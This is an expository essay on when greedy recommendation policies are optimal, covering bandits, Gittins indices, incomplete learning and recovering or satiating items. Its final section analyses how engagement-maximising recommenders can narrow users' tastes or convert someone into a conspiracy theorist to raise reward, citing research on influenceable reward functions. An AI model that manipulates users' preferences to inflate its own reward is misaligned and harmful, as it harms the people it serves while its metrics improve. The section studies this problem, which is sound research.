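| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.581 |

With any of the first three records, the talk show is a better choice than the cooking show, even though its expected rate is lower. The index always falls as evidence accumulates if the average stays the same, which is consistent with Gittins and Wang's result on uncertain arms.

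The greedy policy again earns 6.0. A simple alternative is to show the talk show once, keep it forever if the user finishes the episode, and otherwise return to the cooking show. That earns

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6.67 + 0.5 × 6.0) = 6.2.

The optimal policy earns somewhat more, because it can also leave the talk show later.

Uncertainty raises the index more when the player is more patient. Russo proves in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) that for normally distributed beliefs and rewards, the index approaches the β-quantile of the belief about the arm's mean as β approaches 1. At β = 0.99, the player believes there is a 99% chance that the mean is below this quantile. A very patient player therefore judges each arm by roughly the highest mean that is still plausible. Many practical algorithms similarly rank arms by an *upper confidence bound*.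 Russo warns that the equivalence holds only in the limit. If rewards are noisy and the horizon is short, these algorithms can make wasteful trials that the index policy would avoid.

Greedy choice can still be suboptimal when it looks one step ahead. Scully and Terenin give an example without discounting, in which a player pays 1 to open a box and can keep only one prize at the end. The player already has an offer of 10. Box A contains 14 or nothing with equal chances, and box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the player could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But when the player can open the second box if the first is empty, starting with B earns 11.4 on average, and starting with A earns 11.3.

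### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

Suppose the user would in fact finish 80% of the talk show's episodes, and has finished the first one, which the service showed as part of a promotion. The estimated finish rate is now 2/3, so the greedy policy shows the talk show again rather than the cooking show.

- If the user finishes the second episode (probability 0.8), the estimate rises to 3/4 and the service continues.
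- If the user abandons it (probability 0.2), the estimate falls to 1/2 and the service returns to the cooking show.
- After that, neither number changes, because the service gets no new data on the talk show.

The same thing can happen after a longer run of episodes. Counting all the ways the estimate can fall below 0.6, there is a 32% chance that the greedy policy eventually drops the talk show. The user then finishes 0.2 fewer episodes a day, on average, for as long as the service lasts. An estimate that is too low can stop the showings that would correct it, whereas one that is too high leads to more showings, which correct it.

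The service can also get stuck when it knows neither rate in advance. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the standard example, in which a greedy player tries each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest average so far. If the best arm fails on its first trial and another succeeds, the best arm's average is 0 and the other's always stays above 0, so the player never tries the best arm again.

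*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the loss. If a user finishes the best of ten items 60% of the time and each of the others 50%, greedy choice loses at least 0.04 finishes a day on average. More initial sampling makes such a loss less likely, but for any fixed number of initial trials there is some problem in which greedy choice keeps losing a constant amount per round, because the best arm can fail in all its initial trials while another arm succeeds in all of its own.

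### The optimal policy can also give up too soon

The optimal discounted policy sometimes drops the better item for good, so a policy that does this isn't necessarily suboptimal. In the example with the promotion, the optimal policy drops the talk show about 10% of the time.

If the service starts from the uniform prior instead, the optimal policy drops the talk show after a single abandoned episode. To see why, suppose that one more showing would reveal the finishing rate exactly. The estimate is now 1/3, so that showing would cost 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 in expected reward. In return, the service could keep the talk show whenever its rate turned out to be above 0.6. The later days have a total discounted weight of 9, so this would be worth

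9 × ∫ from 0.6 to 1 of (p − 0.6) · 2(1 − p) dp = 0.192.

Even perfect information would not be worth the reward given up to get it, and an actual viewing provides much less information. There is an 8% chance that the talk show's rate is above 0.6 and the user still abandons the first episode. In that case, the optimal policy returns to the cooking show and never corrects the mistake.

Greater patience makes such mistakes rarer but does not remove them. At β = 0.99, the same calculation shows that the optimal policy gives up after at most three abandoned episodes in a row, which could still happen to an excellent show. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a shop that tests two prices optimally can settle on the wrong one. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000)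 extended the result to a broad class of discounted bandits.

Greedy choice is therefore suboptimal against the cooking show because it drops the talk show too early, after one finished and one abandoned episode, when the estimate is 0.5 but the index is still 0.635.

### How much greedy choice can lose

When expected rewards are non-negative and change only because beliefs change, the loss from greedy choice is limited. Let r be the highest expected immediate reward at the start. On average, an arm's estimate in the next round equals its current estimate, and the greedy policy can switch to any arm that has come to look better. Its expected reward therefore never falls from one round to the next, so its expected discounted total is at least r/(1 − β).

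By the gambler argument, no policy earns more than its expected charges, and no charge is higher than the highest index at the start. That index is less than r/(1 − β) by Kleinberg's bound. The optimal total is therefore less than r/(1 − β)², and greedy choice earns at least a fraction 1 − β of it.

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) show in *Incentivizing Exploration* that no better guarantee is possible. At β = 0.9, greedy choice can lose almost 90% of the optimal reward, and at β = 0.99 almost 99%.

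Losses close to the limit occur when success is rare and there are many options. For example, a service might have a user who dislikes nearly everything, and know one item that this user finishes 1% of the time. It also has an unlimited supply of new items. Each has a 0.99% chance of being one the user always finishes, and otherwise the user never finishes it. A new item is slightly less likely to be finished than the known one, so the greedy policy always shows the known one and earns 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The optimal policy tries a new item every day until the user finishes one, then keeps showing that item. It earns 0.91, about nine times as much.

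### When the service learns without trying to

Many papers judge greedy choice by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a player who knows the best arm. A policy succeeds by this measure if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round shrinks to zero, and fails if total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Slivkins and colleagues found exactly when greedy choice succeeds in problems where the player knows a finite list of possible combinations of rates. Suppose that every item has a rate of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the true rates are 0.8 for the talk show and 0.5 for the cooking show. The service can't rule out in advance that the talk show's rate is 0.2. If it keeps showing the cooking show, it will see a rate of 0.5 whether the talk show's rate is 0.2 or 0.8, so it will never learn which is true. Slivkins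 and colleagues call the false combination, 0.2 for the talk show and 0.5 for the cooking show, a *decoy*, meaning a combination in which an inferior arm keeps its true rate but would be the best arm.

Greedy choice succeeds if there is no decoy, and its regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If there is a decoy, greedy choice has a positive chance of getting stuck on the inferior arm forever after one initial sample of each arm. That chance can be very small, but it still makes expected regret grow in proportion to time. With only hits and duds, an item that is worse than another must have the lower rate, 0.2. A service that keeps showing it eventually learns that no other item can be worse, so there is no decoy. Adding the middle rate of 0.5 creates a decoy. The decoy disappears if the service knows that the two rates add up to 1.3, because it can then work out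 the talk show's rate from the cooking show's.

Slivkins and colleagues also find decoys in almost all instances of several standard bandit problems. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) applies the idea to people who choose for themselves after seeing what happened to earlier customers. Together, these people behave like a greedy algorithm and can settle on a worse product.

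#### Different users

In a *contextual* bandit, the player sees information about each round before choosing, such as a visitor's age or viewing history. Suppose the service knows a number X for each visitor that measures how much they like comedy. Showing the comedian earns X − θ more than showing the alternative, where θ is unknown and the same for everyone. The greedy policy shows the comedian to visitors whose X is above its current estimate of θ. If some visitors like comedy so much that the comedian is the better choice for them whatever θ is, the service will keep showing them the comedian. It learns θ from their responses and can then choose better for everyone else.

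Woodroofe introduced this model in 1979 and proved that greedy choice is asymptotically optimal in it as the discount factor approaches 1. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009), in *Woodroofe's One-Armed Bandit Problem Revisited*, attribute the result to his assumption that such enthusiastic visitors always exist. They simulated the model without such visitors, with X between −1 and 1, a true θ of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first response alone has about a 16% chance of pushing the estimate of θ above 1. If it does, the greedy policy never shows the comedian again, because no visitor's X is that high. Over 500 runs, the greedy policy had many poor results, which pulled its average below that of two policies that explored slightly more.

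Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021) studied greedy choice with several arms and more detailed user information in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*. In such models the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the service has to learn the weights. Slivkins and colleagues explain that if each arm's features vary independently and in every direction, even slightly, the rewards from any policy across all contexts are enough to work out every weight. There is then no decoy, though one can exist if some direction is missing from the data.

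Variety among users is enough only when a formula of this kind lets the service use one user's response to predict another's. Slivkins and colleagues also consider rewards whose only restriction is that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards. Decoys then exist in almost every case, however diverse the users are. A recommender can therefore rely on its users' variety only as far as their tastes follow a common pattern that its model can represent.

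#### Many similar items

A very large catalogue can also help. The greedy policy may drop many good items after unlucky starts, but if enough others are nearly as good, it will probably find one that keeps doing well. Bayati, Hamidi, Johari and colleagues (2020) analysed this case in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*. According to Slivkins and colleagues' summary of the result, greedy choice has low regret when rates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the number of arms is much larger than the square root of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that means many more than 100 arms.

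#### An optimistic start

With few arms, the service can make greedy choice less likely to settle too soon by treating every item as if it already had some good results. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study this method for rewards of 0 or 1. They add the same imaginary trials and successes to every arm's record, choosing numbers that make an untried arm look at least as good as the best real one, and the player then chooses greedily. A larger imaginary record makes the player try bad arms for longer, but the chance of settling on the wrong arm falls exponentially as the record grows.

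If the talk show's true rate is 0.8, the greedy policy drops it in favour of the cooking show with probability 32%. If the service adds one, two or three imaginary finished episodes to the talk show's record, that probability falls to 15%, 8% or 3%. But if the true rate were 0.2, each imaginary episode would delay the right decision by about one showing.

Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on how long the service will run. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on regret and choose the imaginary record that minimises this bound. If there are few enough rounds, it is best to add no imaginary record and use ordinary greedy choice. In their simulations, policies tuned this way matched or outperformed leading exploration methods.

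### Low regret and the highest discounted reward

Regret measures how a policy does over many rounds, counting each round equally. With discounting, the early rounds count most, so a policy can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

The optimal discounted policy for the talk show and the cooking show fails by the standard of long-run regret because it gives up on the talk show after one abandoned episode, even when the show's rate is above 0.6. Averaged over all the possible rates, this mistake alone reduces finished episodes by about 0.011 every day. Greedy choice never shows the talk show, which reduces them by 0.08 every day. Both policies have regret that grows in proportion to time, but only the first is optimal at β = 0.9.

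The reverse can happen in a very large catalogue. If every item is a new show like the talk show, with its rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, greedy choice has low long-run regret but still explores too little to maximize discounted reward. Suppose one show has three finished and two abandoned episodes. Its estimated rate is 0.571, higher than the 0.5 of an untried show, so the greedy policy stays with it. But its index at β = 0.9 is 0.658, against 0.703 for an untried show, so the optimal policy moves on. The greedy policy therefore spends early days on a mediocre show, and those days carry most of the discounted reward.

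Even when users vary, greedy choice doesn't always earn the highest discounted reward. Liang, Wang and Yi (2013) prove this in *One-armed bandit process with a covariate* for a player who sees information about each user before choosing, and two rounds are enough to show it. If an uncertain item looks very slightly worse than a known one for the first user, the greedy policy shows the known item. Showing the uncertain item would sacrifice almost no expected reward and might improve the choice for the second user. Woodroofe's result concerns only the limit as β approaches 1, and at any fixed β the greedy policy can still make this mistake.

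## When a choice changes what later choices pay

Playing a rested arm changes only that arm, but a recommendation can change how someone later responds to every item. Someone who watches a long thriller tonight may have less appetite for thrillers tomorrow, less patience for anything long, and a stronger habit of opening the app at bedtime.

A *Markov decision process* allows for such effects. In each round the player sees a state s, takes an action a and receives an expected reward r(s, a). The next state s′ is random, with probabilities that depend on s and a. In a recommender the actions are the items, and the state includes the user's tastes, habits and boredom as well as whatever the service has learned about them. A rested bandit is the special case in which the state is a list of arm states and each action moves only one entry. The best achievable total V satisfies

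V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β E[ V(s′) | s, a ] }.

### The continuation-value test

Let g be the greedy action in state s. It is at least as good as another action a if

r(s, g) − r(s, a) ≥ β ( E[ V(s′) | s, a ] − E[ V(s′) | s, g ] ).

The left side is how much more immediate reward the greedy action yields than the alternative a. The right side is how much more continuation value a yields than the greedy action, discounted by one step. The greedy policy is optimal from a given starting state if and only if this inequality holds for every a in every state the policy reaches.

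The cooking show and the comedian fail the test. The cooking show's immediate reward is higher by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Showing it leaves the service where it was, with a best total of 6.78. Showing the comedian leads to a best total of 10 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7, or 7.2 on average. The greedy choice therefore gives up 0.9 × (7.2 − 6.78) = 0.378 in later reward, which is more than the 0.3 it gains immediately.

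V is usually unknown, so one can instead use W, the greedy policy's total, which is easier to compute or bound. The greedy policy is optimal if, from every state, departing from it for one choice and then returning to it does not raise the total. This must hold even in states that the greedy policy never visits, because a departure might lead to one of them. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) relies on this one-step deviation principle, and many of the results below compare policies that differ in one choice.

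If the choice of item has no effect on the next state, the right side is zero and greedy choice is optimal for every β. This is true of a service that already knows its response rates and sees each visitor only once. If the service is still learning those rates, its knowledge is part of the state, so a choice that teaches it something affects the next state. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017) lists similar cases for tracking a changing quantity. Greedy choice is optimal there if β is zero, if the quantity takes a new independent value each round, or if its next value is certain. In all of these cases, observations have no use for later decisions.

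### Rewards that split into a state term and an action term

Choices can affect later states and still leave a simple problem. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives three principal conditions:

- The reward is the sum of a term for the current state and a term for the action, r(s, a) = L(s) + K(a).
- The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the current state.
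- The best action in a certain one-round problem can be repeated for ever.

To find the one-round problem, write out the discounted total:

L(s_0) + K(a_0) + β L(s_1) + β K(a_1) + β² L(s_2) + …

The first action alone determines the distribution of s_1, so one can credit the term β L(s_1) to a_0, the term β² L(s_2) to a_1, and so on. With

M(a) = K(a) + β E[ L(s′) | a ],

the expected total becomes

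L(s_0) + E[ M(a_0) + β M(a_1) + β² M(a_2) + … ].

The player can't change L(s_0), and no later term can exceed the largest value of M. Repeating the action that maximises M is therefore optimal, as long as it stays available.

Sobel calls this solution "myopic" because it comes from a single static problem, but it is not greedy in the sense used here. The greedy policy maximises K(a), since L(s) is the same for every item shown today, while M(a) also includes the discounted value of the state that the item leads to.

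Suppose a user arrives each evening either rested or tired, and being rested adds 0.4 to the expected reward from any item. A cliffhanger has K = 0.5 and leaves the user tired the next evening. A documentary has K = 0.3 and leaves the user rested. At β = 0.9, M is 0.5 for the cliffhanger and 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66 for the documentary. If the user starts tired, the greedy policy shows a cliffhanger every evening, for a total discounted reward of 5.0, while showing only documentaries gives 6.6. The greedy policy is optimal here only if β is at most 1/2, because only then is the cliffhanger's immediate advantage of 0.2 at least as large as the discounted loss of 0.4β from leaving the user tired.

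Sobel's conditions make the comparison much easier. Because the next state doesn't depend on the current one, today's item affects the user for only one round, and the player needs to know only the next state term, not the whole continuation value. Sobel reports that several models of competition among a few firms satisfy these conditions. The later paper *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* uses "myopic" in the same way, for an optimum that can be found by solving a series of static problems, and applies the idea to revenue management and investment. A theorem of this kind supports greedy choice only when the static problem's objective ranks choices in the same order as their immediate rewards.

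In *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”*, Köchel (1985) showed by example that Sobel's assumptions had to be somewhat stronger. He offered several ways to strengthen them so that the myopic policy is optimal from every initial state.

The initial state can matter. Suppose a lesson gives a reward of 1, but the service can show it only on the day after an introduction or another lesson. An introduction gives 0.5 and a film clip gives 0.6, and both are always available. The lesson is the best action in the one-round problem, and once the service has shown one, it can keep showing them forever. But if the service showed a clip yesterday, it can choose only between a clip and an introduction today. Comparing those two by M favours the clip, today and every day after, for a total of 6 at β = 0.9. Showing an introduction today and lessons every day after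 would give 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

### Arms that also change while they wait

The index theorem does not cover restless arms. The general restless problem is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to solve every case. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *On Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, note that the problem is PSPACE-hard even if every transition is deterministic. Positive results about greedy choice therefore concern arms with a special structure.

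O'Flaherty (1989), in *Some results on two-armed bandits when both projects vary*, found two sufficient conditions for greedy choice to be optimal with two arms. The first is, roughly, that an arm's prospects improve more when the player chooses it than when it is idle. O'Flaherty makes this precise using stochastic dominance (one random outcome dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level). Choosing the leading arm then gives a higher expected reward today and also tends to increase its lead. A taste that grows with exposure could behave like this, if all tastes grow by the same rule.

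O'Flaherty's second condition is that chosen and unchosen arms both follow normal *martingales* whose variances don't depend on the history of choices. In a martingale, the expected next value equals the present value. Suppose each arm's reward is its current level. In each round, the level of the chosen arm moves by a random amount with variance 4, and the level of the idle arm by an independent amount with variance 1. Whichever arm the player chooses, the difference between the levels changes by an amount with variance 5, and the expected sum of the levels stays the same. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the size of their difference, so the expected larger reward in every later round is the same for either choice. The player therefore loses nothing later by taking the larger reward now. This argument needs exactly two arms, since with three the choice affects which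 differences between levels vary most.

#### Sensing radio channels

Most other positive results come from radio engineering. A transmitter can use one of N channels in each time slot, and each channel switches at random between good and bad. Testing a channel gives a reward of 1 if it is good and reveals nothing about the others.

The same model would fit a user who is or isn't in the mood for each of several topics. Let p_11 be the probability that today's mood for a topic continues tomorrow, and p_01 the probability that a topic the user isn't in the mood for today becomes welcome tomorrow. If ω is the service's probability that the user is in the mood for a topic today, and the service doesn't show that topic, tomorrow's probability is

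ω p_11 + (1 − ω) p_01.

Moods are *positively correlated* over time if p_11 is greater than p_01. The greedy policy then soon settles into showing one topic until the user abandons an item, and switching to the topic it has gone longest without showing. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007) establishes this kind of structure for identical channels and notes that the policy needs no computation and little memory. The paper also proves that the greedy policy is optimal with two channels.

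An example with two topics and two days shows why greedy choice does so well. The service stays with the first day's topic if the user was in the mood for it and otherwise switches to the other. On the second day it therefore shows a topic the user was in the mood for on the first day, if there was one. The expected reward on the second day is the same whichever topic the service opened with, so opening with the more promising one raises the first day's expected reward without lowering the second's.

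*Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) proves that greedy choice is optimal for any number of identical, independent channels with positive correlation. With negative correlation, where a good channel is more likely than a bad one to be bad in the next slot, greedy choice is still optimal for two or three channels, but the paper gives a counterexample with four. Greedy choice is also optimal in a related problem with two arms, only one of which produces rewards at any time. *Exact solution of the Bellman equation for a β-discounted reward* (1999) proves this for the case where rewards arrive at random moments and the productive arm can change.

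The results become weaker when the player tests several channels at once. Liu, Wang and Chen (2011) found in *On Optimality of Greedy Policy for a Class of Standard Reward Function* that, for positively correlated channels, greedy choice of one channel, or of all but one, is optimal for every β up to 1. For numbers of channels in between, their result requires β to satisfy a further condition that depends on the reward function. Wang and Chen (2012) explain in *On Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that greedy choice is optimal if the player earns one unit for each good channel found, but may not be if the player earns one unit in total for finding any. When the channels have different transition probabilities, they guarantee optimality only if β is below a threshold set by the reward function.

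The limits on β come from how long differences between channels last. Let δ = p_11 − p_01, and suppose the player earns one unit per good channel. If the chance that a channel is good today rises by some amount, the chance for tomorrow rises by δ times as much, and for the day after by δ² times as much. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that raising today's chance by d adds at most

d (1 + βδ + (βδ)² + …)

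to the greedy policy's total, where δ is the largest value for any channel. At β = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, this is at most 1.82d.

*Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multiarmed Bandit with Imperfect Observation* (Wang, 2016) allows more than two states and noisy observations. One of its conditions is that the immediate rewards in neighbouring states differ by enough to outweigh later effects, which are weighted by βλ/(1 − βλ). Here λ measures how much of a difference remains after one round. With two states, λ is δ, and the condition reduces to βδ ≤ 1/2. Identical channels with perfect observation need no such limit, so greedy choice may still be optimal when Wang's condition fails.

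These channels all change on their own, and the player's choice only determines which of them the player observes. In a recommender, this would mean that showing comedies does not change a user's mood for comedy. If comedies made the user tired of comedy, or fonder of it, p_11 and p_01 would depend on what the service showed, and the theorems about channel sensing would no longer apply.

### Items that recover after a rest

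Suppose item A pays 1 if the service did not show it in the previous round and 0.6 if it did. Item B always pays 0.5. The greedy policy shows A every time, because even 0.6 is more than 0.5. Starting with A rested, at β = 0.9 it earns

1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4.

Alternating between A and B earns 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and so on, which is worth

(1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) = 7.63.

The greedy policy fails because A recovers while the service shows B. If A stayed at 0.6 after its first showing, it would be a deteriorating arm and the greedy policy would be optimal. Right after A is shown, showing it again earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 more at that step than switching to B. But it leaves A tired at the next step, and the best discounted total from that point is 7.37 instead of the 7.63 available with A rested. After discounting, this loses 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.24, which is more than the 0.1 gained.

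The test based on the greedy policy's own total gives the exact range of β for which greedy choice is optimal. Under that policy, starting with A rested instead of tired raises the total by 0.4, because only the first reward differs. The test therefore requires 0.1 ≥ 0.4β, or β ≤ 1/4.

*Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) studies arms whose expected reward is an unknown function of the time since the player last chose them. A shopper who has just bought a television has little use for another, but may want one when the first nears the end of its life. Interest in a television series can instead fade if the viewer hasn't seen an episode for a while. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder estimate these functions from data and choose several items at a time by comparing whole sequences. In the example with A and B, a service that plans two rounds at a time shows A twice, then alternates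 B and A forever. It earns 7.51, most of what it would earn by alternating from the start.

In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues describe earlier work that modelled boredom in recommender systems as a rested bandit. That work needed a more general reinforcement learning framework because interest can return after a break.

#### When all the items tire the user equally

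Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give a recovery model in which greedy choice can be optimal. Each item has a satiation level that starts at zero. Showing the item adds 1 to the level, and the level then shrinks by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, in every round. The reward is

b − λ × (current satiation),

where b is the item's reward when fresh and λ is the strength of the effect. Let b = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 for two songs. Playing one song over and over gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, down towards zero. Alternating gives 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and so on, levelling off at about 0.67.

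Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal for any number of rounds if b, λ and γ are the same for every item and the changes are not random. The policy plays the items in a fixed cycle. Two showings of the same item k rounds apart reduce the total by λγ^k, so spacing them out raises the total, and a cycle spaces them as evenly as possible. Their theorem covers undiscounted totals, but it extends to discounted ones, because a discounted total is a positively weighted sum of the undiscounted totals after each round, and the same cycle maximises all of them.

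The result depends on the items being equally good. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 again, but let one song pay 1.875 when fresh and the other 1. Over four rounds, the greedy policy plays the better song three times and then reaches a tie at 1, for a total of 5.375. Playing the other song in the third round and saving the better one for the fourth gives

1.875 + 1.375 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.75.

The better song was still ahead in the third round, by 0.125, but a rest raised its next reward by 0.5.

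Planning several rounds ahead limits this loss. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues prove a general bound, which implies that a policy that plans ten rounds at a time loses at most about 0.2 per round over 100 rounds when γ is at most 0.5 and λ is at most 1. For greedy choice, which plans one round at a time, the same bound is about 2 per round, which is too loose to be very informative.

Finding the best sequence exactly is harder. In *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022) consider arms whose rewards never fall as the time since their last play grows. They note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even if the player knows all the reward functions. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) reports that the 2022 paper's planning method guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e,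 or about 63%, of the optimal reward when the player chooses one arm per round. Better guarantees are possible when the rewards have more structure. In *Recharging Bandits*, Immorlica describes approximation methods for rewards that rise with each extra round of rest, but by less each time.

### How large a lead is enough

In most recommender systems, nobody knows V, or even all the relevant features of the user state. A rough bound can still show that greedy choice is optimal if each recommendation has little effect on users or the effects fade quickly.

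Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and switching from one item to another changes the distribution of the next state by at most ε in *total variation*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If ε = 0.01, for example, no choice of item can change the chance that the user comes back tomorrow in a given mood by more than one percentage point. The two distributions then agree on all but ε of the probability, so the expected continuation values differ by at most

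ε (max V − min V).

Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − β), a greedy action always passes the test if its lead in immediate reward is at least

βε / (1 − β).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.99, the bound is 0.99, nearly the largest lead possible. A one-percent influence can matter this much because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the influence permanently determines the user's response. Suppose a new user will permanently become either a fan who finishes everything or someone who finishes nothing. One item gives a reward of 0.98 today and a 50% chance of producing a fan, while another gives no reward today and a 51% chance. The second item is better because a fan is worth 100 from tomorrow on, so the extra 1% chance adds 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, more than the 0.98 given up today.

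The bound improves if differences between users fade. Take any two user states and show the same item in both. Suppose the resulting distributions of the next state are never more than ρ apart in total variation. If D is the largest difference in V between two states, then

D ≤ 1 + βρD, and so D ≤ 1 / (1 − βρ).

The 1 accounts for the difference in today's reward, and βρD accounts for the difference that carries over to tomorrow. A sufficient lead is therefore βε/(1 − βρ). With β = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives the following figures.

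| Share of a difference that can survive one step (ρ) | Largest difference in V | Sufficient lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

Boredom that mostly passes within a few days belongs near the top of the table, and a lasting habit belongs near the bottom. The persistence of an effect can matter more than its size. Halving the size ε halves the sufficient lead, while reducing the persistence ρ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides that lead by more than five.

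If an item's reward varies by at most R between user states, one can multiply the sufficient lead by R. For A and B in the recovery example, the next state depends only on the item, so ρ = 0. Switching items always changes the next state, so ε = 1, and the reward from A varies by 0.4, so R = 0.4. The bound is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while the exact figure was about 0.24. The bound is exact for the cliffhanger and the documentary.

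In a large catalogue the two best items will often have nearly equal expected rewards, so the best item's lead will be too small to pass the test. Even then, each greedy choice loses at most βε/(1 − βρ) compared with the optimal one. The greedy policy therefore loses at most about 0.09 per round when ρ = 0.9, and about 0.01 when ρ = 0.

These figures assume the service already knows how users respond. If it is still learning, ε can be as large as 1, because showing the talk show always changes the estimate of its finishing rate, and showing something else never does.

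Even when ε is small, the user can also change a great deal over many rounds. Suppose two services show different items every day to the same kind of user, and ε = 0.01 per day. If differences can last forever, the distributions of the user's state can be as much as 0.63 apart in total variation after 100 days. If differences fade with ρ = 0.9, the distributions can never be more than ε/(1 − ρ) = 0.1 apart.

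## Why an optimal recommender need not be a safe one

The tests so far compare only the rewards a service could collect, so a policy can be optimal and still leave the user worse off. A policy that does the user no harm can also be far from optimal.

Call a policy *safe* if it leaves users no worse off later than a stated reference policy would, by a stated standard of welfare. If w_t is how well day t goes for the user by that standard, the policy is safe when

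E[w_t under the policy] ≥ E[w_t under the reference policy]

for every later day t and every kind of user. There is no discounting here, because neither the service's impatience nor the chance that the user leaves makes a bad day next year less bad for the user.

The condition also covers users who leave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a media outlet whose inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. Average engagement could then rise even though no reader likes the stories more than before.

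The reference policy might be no service at all, a feed that is the same for everyone, or last year's version of the recommender. A recommender can be safe relative to one of these and unsafe relative to another. For example, a feed that makes people slightly less informed than they would be with no service could still be an improvement on last year's version.

### A user whose tastes can narrow

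Suppose a user starts with *broad* tastes, and each day the service shows either a balanced item or a sensational one. While the user's tastes are broad, a balanced item earns a reward of 0.6 and leaves them broad. A sensational item earns x and has a 0.2 probability of making them *narrow*. Narrow tastes are permanent and leave the user worse off. Once the user's tastes are narrow, a sensational item earns y and a balanced one earns 0.2. Let β = 0.95, so that a reward of 1 every day has a discounted total of 20. The reference policy is to show a balanced item every day.

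Balanced items every day earn 0.6 × 20 = 12. If S is the total from showing sensational items every day, then

S = x + 0.95 (0.8 S + 0.2 × 20y), and so S = (x + 3.8y) / 0.24.

When y is above 0.2, the better of these two plans is optimal, because the recommender faces the same choice each day with a broad user and should always show a narrow user sensational items. Four pairs of values cover every combination of optimal or not and safe or not.

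| x | y | Greedy choice for a broad user | Greedy total | Best total | Greedy optimal? | Greedy safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | balanced | 12 | 12 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | balanced | 12 | 16.33 | no | yes |
| 0.65 | 0.9 | sensational | 16.96 | 16.96 | yes | no |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | sensational | 7.46 | 12 | no | no |

The safety of greedy choice depends only on whether x is below 0.6, since that determines what a broad user sees. Whether it is optimal also depends on y, because sensational items earn more in the long run when x + 3.8y is above 2.88. Greedy choice is optimal when x is above 0.6 and x + 3.8y is above 2.88, or when both are below those thresholds.

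At (0.65, 0.9), greedy choice passes the continuation-value test in every state, but it seriously harms the user. After ten days, the user has an 89% chance of having narrow tastes. The expected discounted number of days with broad tastes is 4.2, compared with 20 under the reference policy. The service would not detect the harm from its own figures, because its reward rises from 0.65 to 0.9 as the user gets worse off.

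At (0.5, 0.9), the greedy policy protects the user but loses about 27% of the available reward. Planning further ahead to recover that loss would make the recommender unsafe. At (0.65, 0.3), however, planning ahead would be better for both the service and the user.

### Whose preferences count

The model simply assumes that narrow tastes are worse. A user whose tastes have narrowed and who responds eagerly to sensational items might disagree, and then someone has to decide whether to go by the user's opinion before or after the change.

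*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with decision processes in which the person's ratings can change along with the state. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100.

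Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives during each round. Over two rounds, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him is optimal. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise cumulative engagement implicitly use this kind of objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

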